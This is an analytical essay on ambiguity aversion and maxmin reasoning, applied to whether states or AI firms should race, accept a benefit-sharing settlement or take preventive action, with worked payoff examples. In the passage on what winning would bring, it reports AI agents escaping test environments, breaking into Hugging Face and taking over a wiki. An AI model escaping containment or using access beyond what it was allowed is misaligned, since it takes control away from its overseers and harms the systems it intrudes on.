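# Ambiguity Aversion and Worst-Case Reasoning in the Choice Between an AI Race and a Settlement

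## Race, settlement and decisions without known probabilities

An AI race is a competition in which states or companies develop advanced artificial intelligence as fast as possible, each hoping to dominate its rivals. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for a bet with known odds over a comparable bet with unknown ones. It is relevant to AI races because nobody in one knows the odds. A government deciding whether to push its laboratories to full speed has no record of how often countries in its position win, what winning brings, or how often winners lose control of what they have built.

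Such an actor has broadly three options. It can race, which for a company means training the next model as soon as the chips are ready. It can accept a settlement, meaning an agreement to limit or pace development and share the benefits. The actor's guaranteed share is the part of AI-enabled wealth and security that the settlement promises it. This share is firm if the other parties are sure to keep the promise and doubtful if they might not. Finally, the actor can take preventive action, meaning sabotage, attack or coercion intended to stop a rival's project before it gives that rival dominance.

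These options can overlap, since preventive action might serve as the penalty for breaking a settlement. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cite work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain US–Chinese cooperation.

### The settlements on offer in late 2026

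In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, though not to stop training them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones, as far as the difficulty of verifying compliance allows. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing. They also note that pacing faces an obstacle because each firm may reason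 that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

Some commitments followed quickly, but most were thin. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it made industry self-regulation Washington's official response. Basu noted that the text refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start". A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation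 On AI*). The White House said the two governments' next exchange would take place by November.

The two most recent proposals date from November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Amodei still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

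Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their own text, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also shows the pull of the race. It credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, and acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

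None of this is a full settlement. Amodei's three steps and OpenAI's two principles cover pace, capability and oversight, but not how the gains would be divided. An actor in December 2026 therefore could not sign up to a firm guaranteed share, which serves here only as a benchmark for comparison. The available agreement is closer to a doubtful promise whose enforcement terms have not been set.

### Known and unknown odds

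In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from what decision theorists now call ambiguity. Under risk, a decision maker knows the probabilities, as a roulette player does. Under ambiguity, the decision maker knows them only within a range or not at all. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it "bounded uncertainty" when only the range is known. For example, an official might be confident that the chance of some outcome lies between 10% and 20% and know nothing more. Bounded uncertainty varies by degree, from a range of 1.99% to 2%, which is very nearly ordinary risk, to a range of 1% to 99%, which is very nearly complete ignorance.

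An expert who is pressed for a single number can always give one. Sunstein cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who granted that a political scientist could put a probability on Norway being a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it. Forecasting who will lead in AI is less far-fetched, but it has some of the same problems. The event has no precedent, and its outcome depends on interactions among many parts of a system. Sunstein gives both as reasons why probabilities may be unavailable. People often fall back on treating every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, because someone who lacks information has no more reason to assume equal chances than unequal ones.

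Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many people do not use that fallback. His example has two urns, each with 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each, and Urn B holds them in a proportion the bettor does not know. The bettor names a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the colours match.

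Most people don't care whether they bet on red or black within either urn, but many prefer urn A to urn B whichever color they are betting on. Preferring urn A looks sensible for each color, but no single probability fits both preferences. If *p* is the bettor's probability of drawing red from urn B, preferring red from urn A means that *p* is below 1/2. Preferring black from urn A means that 1 − *p* is below 1/2, so *p* must also be above 1/2.

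Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He had put questions like this to colleagues and acquaintances, including leading decision theorists, and some stood by their choices after seeing the contradiction. People still disagree about what the pattern proves. Some hold that a rational person must always act on a single probability, and they regard the usual choices as a mistake, like an error in arithmetic. Others see the choices as a reasonable response to limited information and have built decision rules that allow them.

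### Expected utility and maxmin

The standard rule is expected utility. List the possible states of the world, such as "the ball is red" and "the ball is black". Give each state *s* a probability *p*(*s*), and give the result of option *f* in that state a utility *u*(*f*(*s*)), a number for how good the result is for the decision maker. The expected utility of the option is the sum

EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)),

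and the rule is to pick the option with the highest sum. It needs exactly one probability for each state, which is why it cannot accommodate Ellsberg's bettors.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler relaxed that requirement in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Their decision maker has a set of priors, *C*, which contains all the probability distributions that the decision maker regards as admissible. The rating of an option is its lowest expected utility over that set:

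V(*f*) = min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)).

The decision maker then picks the option with the highest rating. The rule is named for its two steps, a minimum over priors and then a maximum over options. If the set contains only one prior, the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility.

Suppose the bettor has learned that urn B holds at least 30 balls of each colour, and for simplicity let utility equal dollars. A bet on either colour from urn A has an expected value of $50. A bet on either colour from urn B has an expected value somewhere between $30 and $70, and a bettor who follows maxmin values it at $30. So the bettor prefers urn A for both colours, without contradiction.

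The two low ratings come from different priors. The worst admissible case for the bet on red is an urn with 30 red balls, and for the bet on black it is an urn with 70 red balls. A maxmin decision maker therefore judges each option by the prior that is worst for that option, rather than applying one pessimistic forecast to all of them. This matters a great deal when the options are a race and a settlement.

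Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preference. The distinctive condition is a preference for hedging, which requires that if a decision maker is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In urn B, the hedge is to let a fair coin decide which colour to bet on. Judged before the toss, this gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50 under maxmin, compared with $30 for a bet on either colour alone. A guaranteed share in a settlement has some of the same appeal, because its value does not depend on which side would have won the race.

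People often confuse maxmin with maximin, an older, cruder rule that ignores probabilities and rates each option by its worst possible outcome. If the same bettor can choose between $20 for certain and the bet on red from urn B, maximin selects the $20 because the bet could win nothing, while maxmin selects the bet because its rating is $30. If the certain payment rises to $40, maxmin selects the payment, but someone who applies expected utility with a single probability of one half still bets, since the bet is then worth $50.

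Maxmin and maximin agree when the decision maker can rule nothing out. If urn B might contain no red balls, the lowest expected value of a bet on red is zero, the same as its worst outcome. Maxmin's recommendation therefore depends heavily on how wide the set of priors is. A strong recommendation to avoid a gamble may come from evidence about the odds, or only from a refusal to exclude extreme cases.

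Unlike a bettor drawing from an urn, an actor in an AI race can change the odds. In the second pacing essay, Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the danger depends on what developers and governments do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. But the narrower point, that actions shift the odds, is hard to deny. Racing may provoke rivals to speed up, and settling may give researchers time to make the technology safer. A model of the choice has to allow for this, for instance by giving each option its own range of probabilities.

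Maxmin is one of several rules for choosing when the odds are unknown. Some of the others give weight to the best case as well as the worst, and some are based on the regret that an option might bring.

### Two effects that pull apart

Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with the caution that comes from diminishing marginal utility, where each further unit of wealth adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. Someone with such preferences would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $100. They are cautious because of how they value the outcomes, even though they know the odds, whereas ambiguity aversion is a response to unknown odds. In Ellsberg's bets, both urns pay the same $100 or nothing, so the way a person values money cannot explain a preference for urn A. In an AI race, an actor may want a settlement because a secure share already covers most of what it cares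 about, because it distrusts every estimate of its chances, or for both reasons.

Doubt about the chance of winning a race favours a secure share. If that chance could lie anywhere within a wide range, an actor using maxmin values the race at the lowest chance in the range. Extending the range downward lowers that value further but does not change the value of the secure share. This strengthens the case for sharing made by, among others, the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that a secure part of a vastly larger total can be worth more than a gamble on taking all of it.

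But the same reasoning applies to promises. If a rival might be training a stronger model in secret, or might drop the agreement once it is ahead, an actor using maxmin evaluates the settlement at the highest admissible chance of betrayal. The actor may then prefer to race, or to attack the rival's project while it still can. Sunstein raises a version of this problem for maximin in regulation, where a precaution against one worst case can create uncertain dangers of its own. Ambiguity aversion therefore does not necessarily make a government peaceful. Its choice depends on whether it is less sure of the race or of the other side's word, and on how bad the worst case is under each.

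Few published works apply models of ambiguity directly to AI races. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, know how the rate of disaster depends on their progress, so they face risk rather than ambiguity. Most of the relevant evidence comes from other subjects. The theoretical evidence consists of calculations for a single decision maker, moral arguments such as John Rawls's about choosing without knowing one's own position, models of bargaining and of games, and models of whether people keep to a plan after learning something new. The evidence on how people behave when they don't know the odds comes from laboratory experiments, studies of officials and experts, and historical cases in which states deliberately kept their rivals uncertain.

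## A guaranteed share compared with a race

Eric Drexler's case for sharing rests on the size of the total to be shared and on how little anyone can know about the race. The first part dates from a 2018 talk in which Drexler asked what would happen to conflicts over resources if AI made the total a thousand times larger. When two actors divide a fixed total, one can gain only what the other loses. If they start with equal shares and the total grows by 50%, an actor left with 10% of the new total ends up much poorer than before. If the total becomes a thousand times larger, the same 10% makes that actor 200 times richer.

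Drexler restated this in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* using logarithmic utility, which counts every doubling of resources as equally valuable. A rise from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. On that scale, an actor that keeps half of a total that has grown a thousandfold gains almost ten doublings, and taking 90% instead adds less than one more. Drexler concludes that securing a substantial share matters much more than enlarging it, especially since trying to take most of the total would provoke resistance and perhaps war.

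Drexler concedes in a footnote that, under logarithmic utility, going from 50% to 90% adds the same utility whether the total has grown a thousandfold or not at all. He replies that people judge outcomes from where they stand now, and that most would care far more about doubling a $100,000 income than about doubling a $100 million windfall. This is plausible for personal consumption, but it is less clear that a defence ministry would judge outcomes the same way.

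The choice between racing and settling also depends on what the loser gets. Drexler doesn't calculate this effect, but a simple example shows it. Suppose two equal actors can either split the new total evenly or race, with the winner taking all of the growth and the loser keeping what it has now. With logarithmic utility, racing is better only if the chance of winning is above 58% when the total grows by half, and above 91% when it grows a thousandfold. If the winner instead takes 90% of the new total and the loser 10%, the threshold is 73% however large the growth. Greater abundance therefore strengthens the case for settling mainly when the loser doesn't share in it.

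Drexler's second argument, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, is that no actor can be confident of winning. Experts disagree even about what current systems can do, and new algorithms keep undercutting forecasts based on computing power. States also don't know what their rivals know. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. And better AI may not bring military superiority, because systems that do well in controlled tests often fail against an adversary. Drexler is more confident about the long run, and expects advanced AI to expand productive capacity enormously whatever route its development takes. If that is right, an actor knows more about what a share would be worth than about its chance of winning everything.

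### A worked example

Suppose an actor values winning the race at 100 and losing it at 0, and can instead take a guaranteed share worth 60. These values are utilities, so they already allow for diminishing returns, and a share worth 60 need not be 60% of the total. The actor thinks its chance of winning is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published estimate.

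If an expected-utility actor takes the midpoint, 0.65, as its single probability, it rates the race at 65 and races, while a maxmin actor rates the race at 40 and settles. The midpoint is only a convention, but any single probability above 0.6 would lead to the same disagreement.

More generally, write *W* for the value of winning, *L* for the lower value of losing, *S* for the value of the firm share and *p*ₘᵢₙ for the lowest admissible chance of winning. The share has the same value under every prior, so its worst expected utility is simply *S*. A maxmin actor therefore settles if

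*S* ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ × *W* + (1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ) × *L*.

The share must be worth at least the race's worst expected utility. With the payoffs above, *S* must be at least 100 times *p*ₘᵢₙ.

When the midpoint stays at 0.65, a wider range lowers the smallest share that a maxmin actor will accept. That share falls from 60 to 40 to 30 as the range grows from 0.6–0.7 to 0.4–0.9 to 0.3–1, while expected utility requires 65 throughout. Only the bottom of the range matters, so a maxmin actor with a range of 0.4–0.9 would still value the race at 40 if it learned that its best-case chance was 0.99.

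Leaving the choice to a coin does not help such an actor either. The two bets on Ellsberg's urn B cancel out each other's ambiguity when a coin decides between them, but a firm share has no ambiguity to cancel out that of the race. A fair toss between the share and the race is worth 50, halfway between 40 and 60. This follows from certainty-independence, the condition that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome must not change which one a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) give the condition this name in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the working-paper version of their 1989 article.

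### What winning would bring

Winning might be worth much less than 100. A winner could lose control of its own AI, or achieve dominance only after a rival had attacked. Drexler warns that a state that believes it is losing may see defeat as a threat to its existence and turn to nuclear weapons, which would make growing confidence in victory dangerous in itself. The losing state could, for example, detonate a weapon at high altitude and wreck unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres around.

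Developers have already lost control of AI agents on a smaller scale. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists incidents from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took over a German software wiki as a message board. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they make it harder to assume that whoever builds the strongest system will be able to control it.

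Suppose that winning could be worth anything from 50 to 100. The race's worst expected utility falls from 40 to 0.4 × 50 = 20. An expected-utility actor that uses the midpoints, a 0.65 chance of winning and a value of 75, now rates the race at about 49, so it also prefers the share worth 60. This uncertainty can only reduce the value of winning from 100, so it lowers the average as well as the worst case. The expected-utility actor stops favouring the race once the average value of winning drops below about 92, and a one-in-twelve chance that victory is worthless would be enough to cause that.

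Ambiguity aversion has a separate effect when the value of winning could be either higher or lower than estimated. If winning is worth between 80 and 120, the midpoint is still 100, so an expected-utility maximizer still races. Under maxmin, which uses the low value of 80, the value of the race falls to 32.

These sums combine poor odds with a poor prize, but the two might not be able to occur together. An actor that cuts corners on safety may raise its chance of winning while lowering the value of the win. If the only cases to consider were a 0.4 chance of a prize worth 100 and a 0.9 chance of a prize worth 50, the race's worst expected utility would be 40 again.

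A ruined world could also be worse than defeat. If winning might be worth −20, the worst prior for the race has the highest chance of winning, and the rating is 0.9 × −20 = −18. Learning that victory might be even likelier would then make the race less attractive to a maxmin actor. (All of this treats the settlement as safe, although a catastrophe could happen under an agreement too.)

### How uncertain is the race?

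Whether a range as wide as 0.4 to 0.9 is reasonable depends partly on what it represents. Gilboa and Schmeidler say a set of priors can represent either the decision maker's beliefs, as revealed by choices, or the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. Under the first interpretation, a government that acts as if its chance might be 0.4 simply has a cautious set of priors. Under the second, evidence can show that the range is too wide.

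For the United States and China, some of that evidence is quite precise. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the interval is only about an eighth. Cottier and Bye expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

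Comparing two sites does not give a national total, but broader estimates also show an American lead. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution, Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one and says that American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit its most important ways of expanding.

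This is a serious challenge to Drexler's argument if the question is who will have the most computing power in 2028, since an American chance as low as 0.4 would be hard to defend. It is a weaker challenge if the question is who will win, because progress increases less than proportionally with computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research only about 1.9 times as fast. China could also suddenly eliminate much or all of the lead by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, or by training its own models on the outputs of American ones. The American government may not even know how China uses the chips it has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government cannot find out without something like a rule requiring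 sellers of computing power to identify their customers.

Analysts also disagree about what winning means. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, look beyond frontier models to everything from raw materials to robots. They rate the United States and its partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and the two sides' AI models as equal. For 2035 they describe two opposite scenarios, "Winning" and "Game Over". The difference between them depends heavily on whether Washington builds a coalition or alienates its allies. Anthropic has also published two scenarios for 2028, in one of which China catches up with the United States or even overtakes it. Scenarios like these show what their writers consider possible, but the distance between them is not a measured range of probabilities.

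The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow range for the next two years' computing power and a much wider one for lasting dominance. If better information raised the bottom of the American range to 0.7, a leader using maxmin would value a race for a prize worth 100 at 70 and, like one maximizing expected utility, would turn down the share worth 60. It would then settle only if it doubted the value of the prize. With a chance of winning between 0.7 and 0.9 and a prize worth between 50 and 100, a maxmin leader values the race at 35 and settles, while a leader maximizing expected utility at the midpoints is indifferent. In the original example, a trailing rival's chance of winning would be between 0.1 and 0.6, so with the same payoffs a maxmin rival would accept a share worth as little as 10, which becomes important once the two sides bargain.

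Parrack gives another reason why a leader might slow down that doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion. The United States has so much more computing power than China that it could devote some to safety and security and still do research at least as fast. If so, slowing down would reduce the leader's chance of dominance by less than a strict choice between racing and settling implies.

### When expected utility already settles

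In the running example, the two rules lead to different choices only when the offered share is worth between 40 and 65. Under either rule, a party races if the share is worth less than 40 and settles if it is worth more than 65. How often real offers fall within that range depends on how quickly the value of extra resources diminishes.

Suppose again that the winner of a race takes 90% of the total and the loser 10%, and give those outcomes values of 100 and 0. The chance of winning is still between 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows the value of an equal split and the smallest share of the total acceptable under each rule.

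| How the actor values resources | Value of an equal split | Expected utility at the midpoint accepts | Maxmin accepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In proportion to the amount, *x* | 50 | 62% | 42% |
| Logarithmically | 73 | 42% | 24% |
| With faster diminishing returns (utility −1/*x*) | 90 | 24% | 16% |

With logarithmic utility, the share worth 60 in the running example is about 37% of the total. Whether an actor should accept that share depends on the rule, but an actor offered half would accept under either one. Drexler's first argument can therefore succeed without ambiguity aversion if the offer is generous and the promise is firm. With the faster diminishing returns in the last row, even an actor certain that its chance of winning was 0.9 would gain nothing by turning down an equal split.

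If an actor values resources in proportion to their amount, ambiguity aversion determines its choice. Offered half, it races under expected utility and settles under maxmin. Valuing resources this way is unusual for personal wealth but less strange for a state that sees AI mainly as a source of power. Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem for the argument from abundance. A government that wants dominance for its own sake might value an equal split at only 30, in which case it races under both rules. Under maxmin, it would settle only if it came to think its chance of winning might be 0.3 or lower.

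## Promises that may be broken and the case for preventive action

An actor that settles for half of a vastly larger total depends on the other side to hand over that half years later, perhaps after the other side's AI has made it far stronger than everyone else. By then the other side might see little reason to keep its promise, and perhaps nobody could force it to.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states sometimes fight, even though war destroys things that both sides want. They may have private information about their own strength and so disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney argues that advanced AI makes the commitment problem especially severe. Treaties hold largely because countries can punish whoever breaks them, for example by cutting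 trade. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning dominance that no other country could challenge. It could then ignore any earlier treaty, including one to share the abundance that AI creates. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance of such an advantage was below 10%, because even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces.

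Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. They warn that penalties that matter today could look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Governments and their aims also change, so even a sincere promise reveals little about what a later, far more powerful government would do. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help much either, because a government that planned to betray its rivals would gladly pay to avoid being attacked before it was strong enough to strike.

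The promise Patell and Guest discuss is also smaller than a guaranteed share, because a dominant state could leave its rivals alone and still give them nothing.

### What benefit-sharing proposals offer as enforcement

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits relies on contract law. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits, and that they make the promise before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. On its illustrative scale, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. A company with profits of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion.

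A longer report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute lists safeguards against evasion. The contract could cover subsidiaries, so that a company couldn't move its profits to a unit that hadn't signed. American law would forbid the company to pay the money out as dividends first. Selling the AI to an outsider wouldn't help, since the sale price would count as profit. Small payments in the early years would give a court evidence that the company had meant to be bound. Even so, according to the report, other ways around the clause probably remain, and O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the clause alone could stop a company that deliberately flouted it.

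In 2020, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape a single year's obligation (*Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*). The illustrative scale would take only about $1.7 trillion of such a profit in the 2060 example, so his figure overstates the incentive, but the company could still rationally spend up to that smaller amount. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* adds that courts would be unlikely to award damages in proportion to the loss, so breaking the contract would probably be cheaper than honouring it.

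Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more optimistic. In their game model, companies benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw, even after learning each other's capabilities. But companies must first believe the commitments are credible, and learning that a rival is behind is a weaker temptation to break them than having already won.

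States have no court above them to enforce such a contract. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, consider sharing resources such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, or money. One way to secure cooperation is to share these only with states that comply with safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a related arrangement in which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These penalties work mainly against countries that need the technology and do much less to bind the country that supplies it. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones.

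How secure a promised share is depends on its form. A country can keep chips it has already received, but the owner of an AI system can switch off access to it. Promises of future money are even weaker. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to abandon this model to attract investors. At the end of 2025, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI governance still lacked systematic mechanisms for spreading the benefits.

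Patell and Guest suggest that the stronger side could bind itself to its promises. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would have to be valuable enough to deter a government that stood to gain world dominance, which is perhaps more than any government would agree to risk. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty, but they can't yet make such refusals reliable, and rivals would find it extremely hard to verify that there was no secret system that lacked them.

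### A doubtful share in the worked example

Suppose the actor in the running example puts the probability that the other side keeps its promise between 0.5 and 1. The promised share is still worth 60 if it arrives, and a broken promise is worth 0, the same as losing the race. The worst expected utility of settling is then 0.5 × 60 = 30. The worst expected utility of racing is still 40, so a maxmin actor now races.

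An actor that maximizes expected utility at the midpoints values the settlement at 0.75 × 60 = 45 and the race at 65, so it races, as it did when the promise was firm. Doubt about the promise changes the decision only for the maxmin actor.

Write *q*ₘᵢₙ for the lowest admissible chance that the other side keeps its promise and *B* for the value of a broken promise. A maxmin actor settles if

*q*ₘᵢₙ × *S* + (1 − *q*ₘᵢₙ) × *B* ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ × *W* + (1 − *p*ₘᵢₙ) × *L*.

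If *B* is 0, the probability that the promise is kept must be at least 40/60, or two thirds, in the worst admissible case. A bigger offer can make up for some distrust. If *q*ₘᵢₙ is 0.5, a share worth 80 is enough. If *q*ₘᵢₙ is below 0.4, no share worth less than outright victory is enough.

Reducing the loss from a broken promise also helps. If the actor would still have something worth 20 after a betrayal, the settlement's worst value rises to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40, equal to the race's. What remains might be chips already delivered, or the chance to resume its own programme because inspectors caught the cheating early. An agreement can therefore work without guaranteeing good behaviour forever. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a rival that expects to catch up needs a promise to hold only until it does.

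### Adding preventive action

The actor might also try to stop the rival's project. Suppose preventive action is certain to succeed and has a net value of 45. A maxmin actor now attacks, because 45 exceeds the worst-case values of the race (40) and the doubtful settlement (30). An expected-utility actor who uses the midpoints still races. The maxmin actor attacks even though the other side has offered a share worth 60. It would have settled if the lowest admissible probability that the promise would be kept had been above 0.75.

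Ambiguity aversion looks like a cause of war here only because the attack is assumed to be the one option that can't go wrong. If prevention instead succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 1, and is worth 0 when it fails, its worst-case expected value drops to 0.6 × 45 = 27, which makes it the worst of the three options.

| Option | Worst expected utility | Expected utility at the midpoints |
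|---|---:|---:|
| Race | 40 | 65 |
| Settle, firm promise | 60 | 60 |
| Settle, promise kept with a chance of 0.5 to 1 | 30 | 45 |
| Preventive action, certain to succeed | 45 | 45 |
| Preventive action, succeeds with a chance of 0.6 to 1 | 27 | 36 |

Maxmin ranks the option with the lowest worst-case value last, whether or not it is peaceful. Prevention would match the race only if its lowest admissible chance of success were about 0.89. Giving failure a value of 0 favors prevention, because a failed attack could lead to a nuclear war much worse than losing a race.

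Few governments could be that confident. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* acknowledges that nobody knows how practical it is for countries to sabotage each other's AI projects. In its quantitative model, even extensive attacks limited to computing power would delay American or Chinese progress by only a few years. An attacker might therefore bear all the consequences of an attack and soon face the same choice again, so the value of 45 for "success" is also doubtful. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

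### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The most prominent case for preventive action is *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that great powers will see a rival's lone pursuit of superintelligence as a threat to their survival and will be prepared to sabotage it, through cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes. The prospect of sabotage should then deter everyone from racing. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They present it as the default, but one that governments should try to make more stable.

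Uncertainty about whether the leader could control its superintelligence does not weaken the argument that a rival has reason to intervene. If the leader could control the AI, it might dominate its rivals, and if it couldn't, the AI might disempower everyone.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three premises, with China as the potential saboteur. The premises are that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, that it then acts strongly enough to delay American development by at least six months, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these premises probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. Assigning a single probability to each premise treats the problem as one of risk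 rather than ambiguity.

Delaney also lists objections. China might fear escalation, or expect to catch up by stealing the leader's models. The United States might think China is bluffing, or move its computing into hardened underground sites. There is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, and the leader could expand its training runs in steps too small to provoke a response.

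An unclear threshold can also deter. Delaney's example is that NATO has no bright line for when it will shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that incursions would go unpunished. This is one of the few places in the debate where ambiguity itself contributes to deterrence. A leader using maxmin would judge each further step at the highest admissible chance of an attack, so vagueness would restrain it more than a known, moderate chance would. But vagueness is risky for the rival, because a leader that uses the average chance instead may carry on until it crosses a line it didn't know about.

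### Why racing may invite an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same danger as an argument against racing. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to provoke an attack. If an American project could break nuclear deterrence, China or Russia might reasonably prefer a limited strike on data centres and chip factories to permanent insecurity. The United States could escape this danger only if its rivals failed to see what was at stake, which contradicts the assumption that states are well-informed; if it could hide the project, which is unlikely at the necessary scale; or if its rivals thought they could win, which requires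 a close contest that the United States might lose.

In the running example, the danger of attack can change a maxmin actor's choice from racing to a doubtful settlement. Suppose an attack would reduce the value of racing to 0, and the chance of an attack could be anything up to 0.3. If the highest chance of attack could occur together with the lowest chance of winning, the race's worst value is 0.7 × 40 = 28, just below the settlement's 30. The actor settles whenever the upper limit on the chance of attack is above 0.25.

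But Katzke and Futerman's reasoning also suggests that the two worst cases, a low chance of winning and a high chance of attack, may not coincide. A rival has most reason to attack when it is sure to lose, which is when the actor's chance of winning is highest. If a rival with a good chance of winning wouldn't attack at all, the race is still worth 40 when the actor's chance of winning is 0.4. When that chance is 0.9, the race's value falls below 30 only if the probability of an attack is more than two thirds. The risk of attack therefore gives an actor that is far ahead a much stronger reason to settle than it gives one in an even contest.

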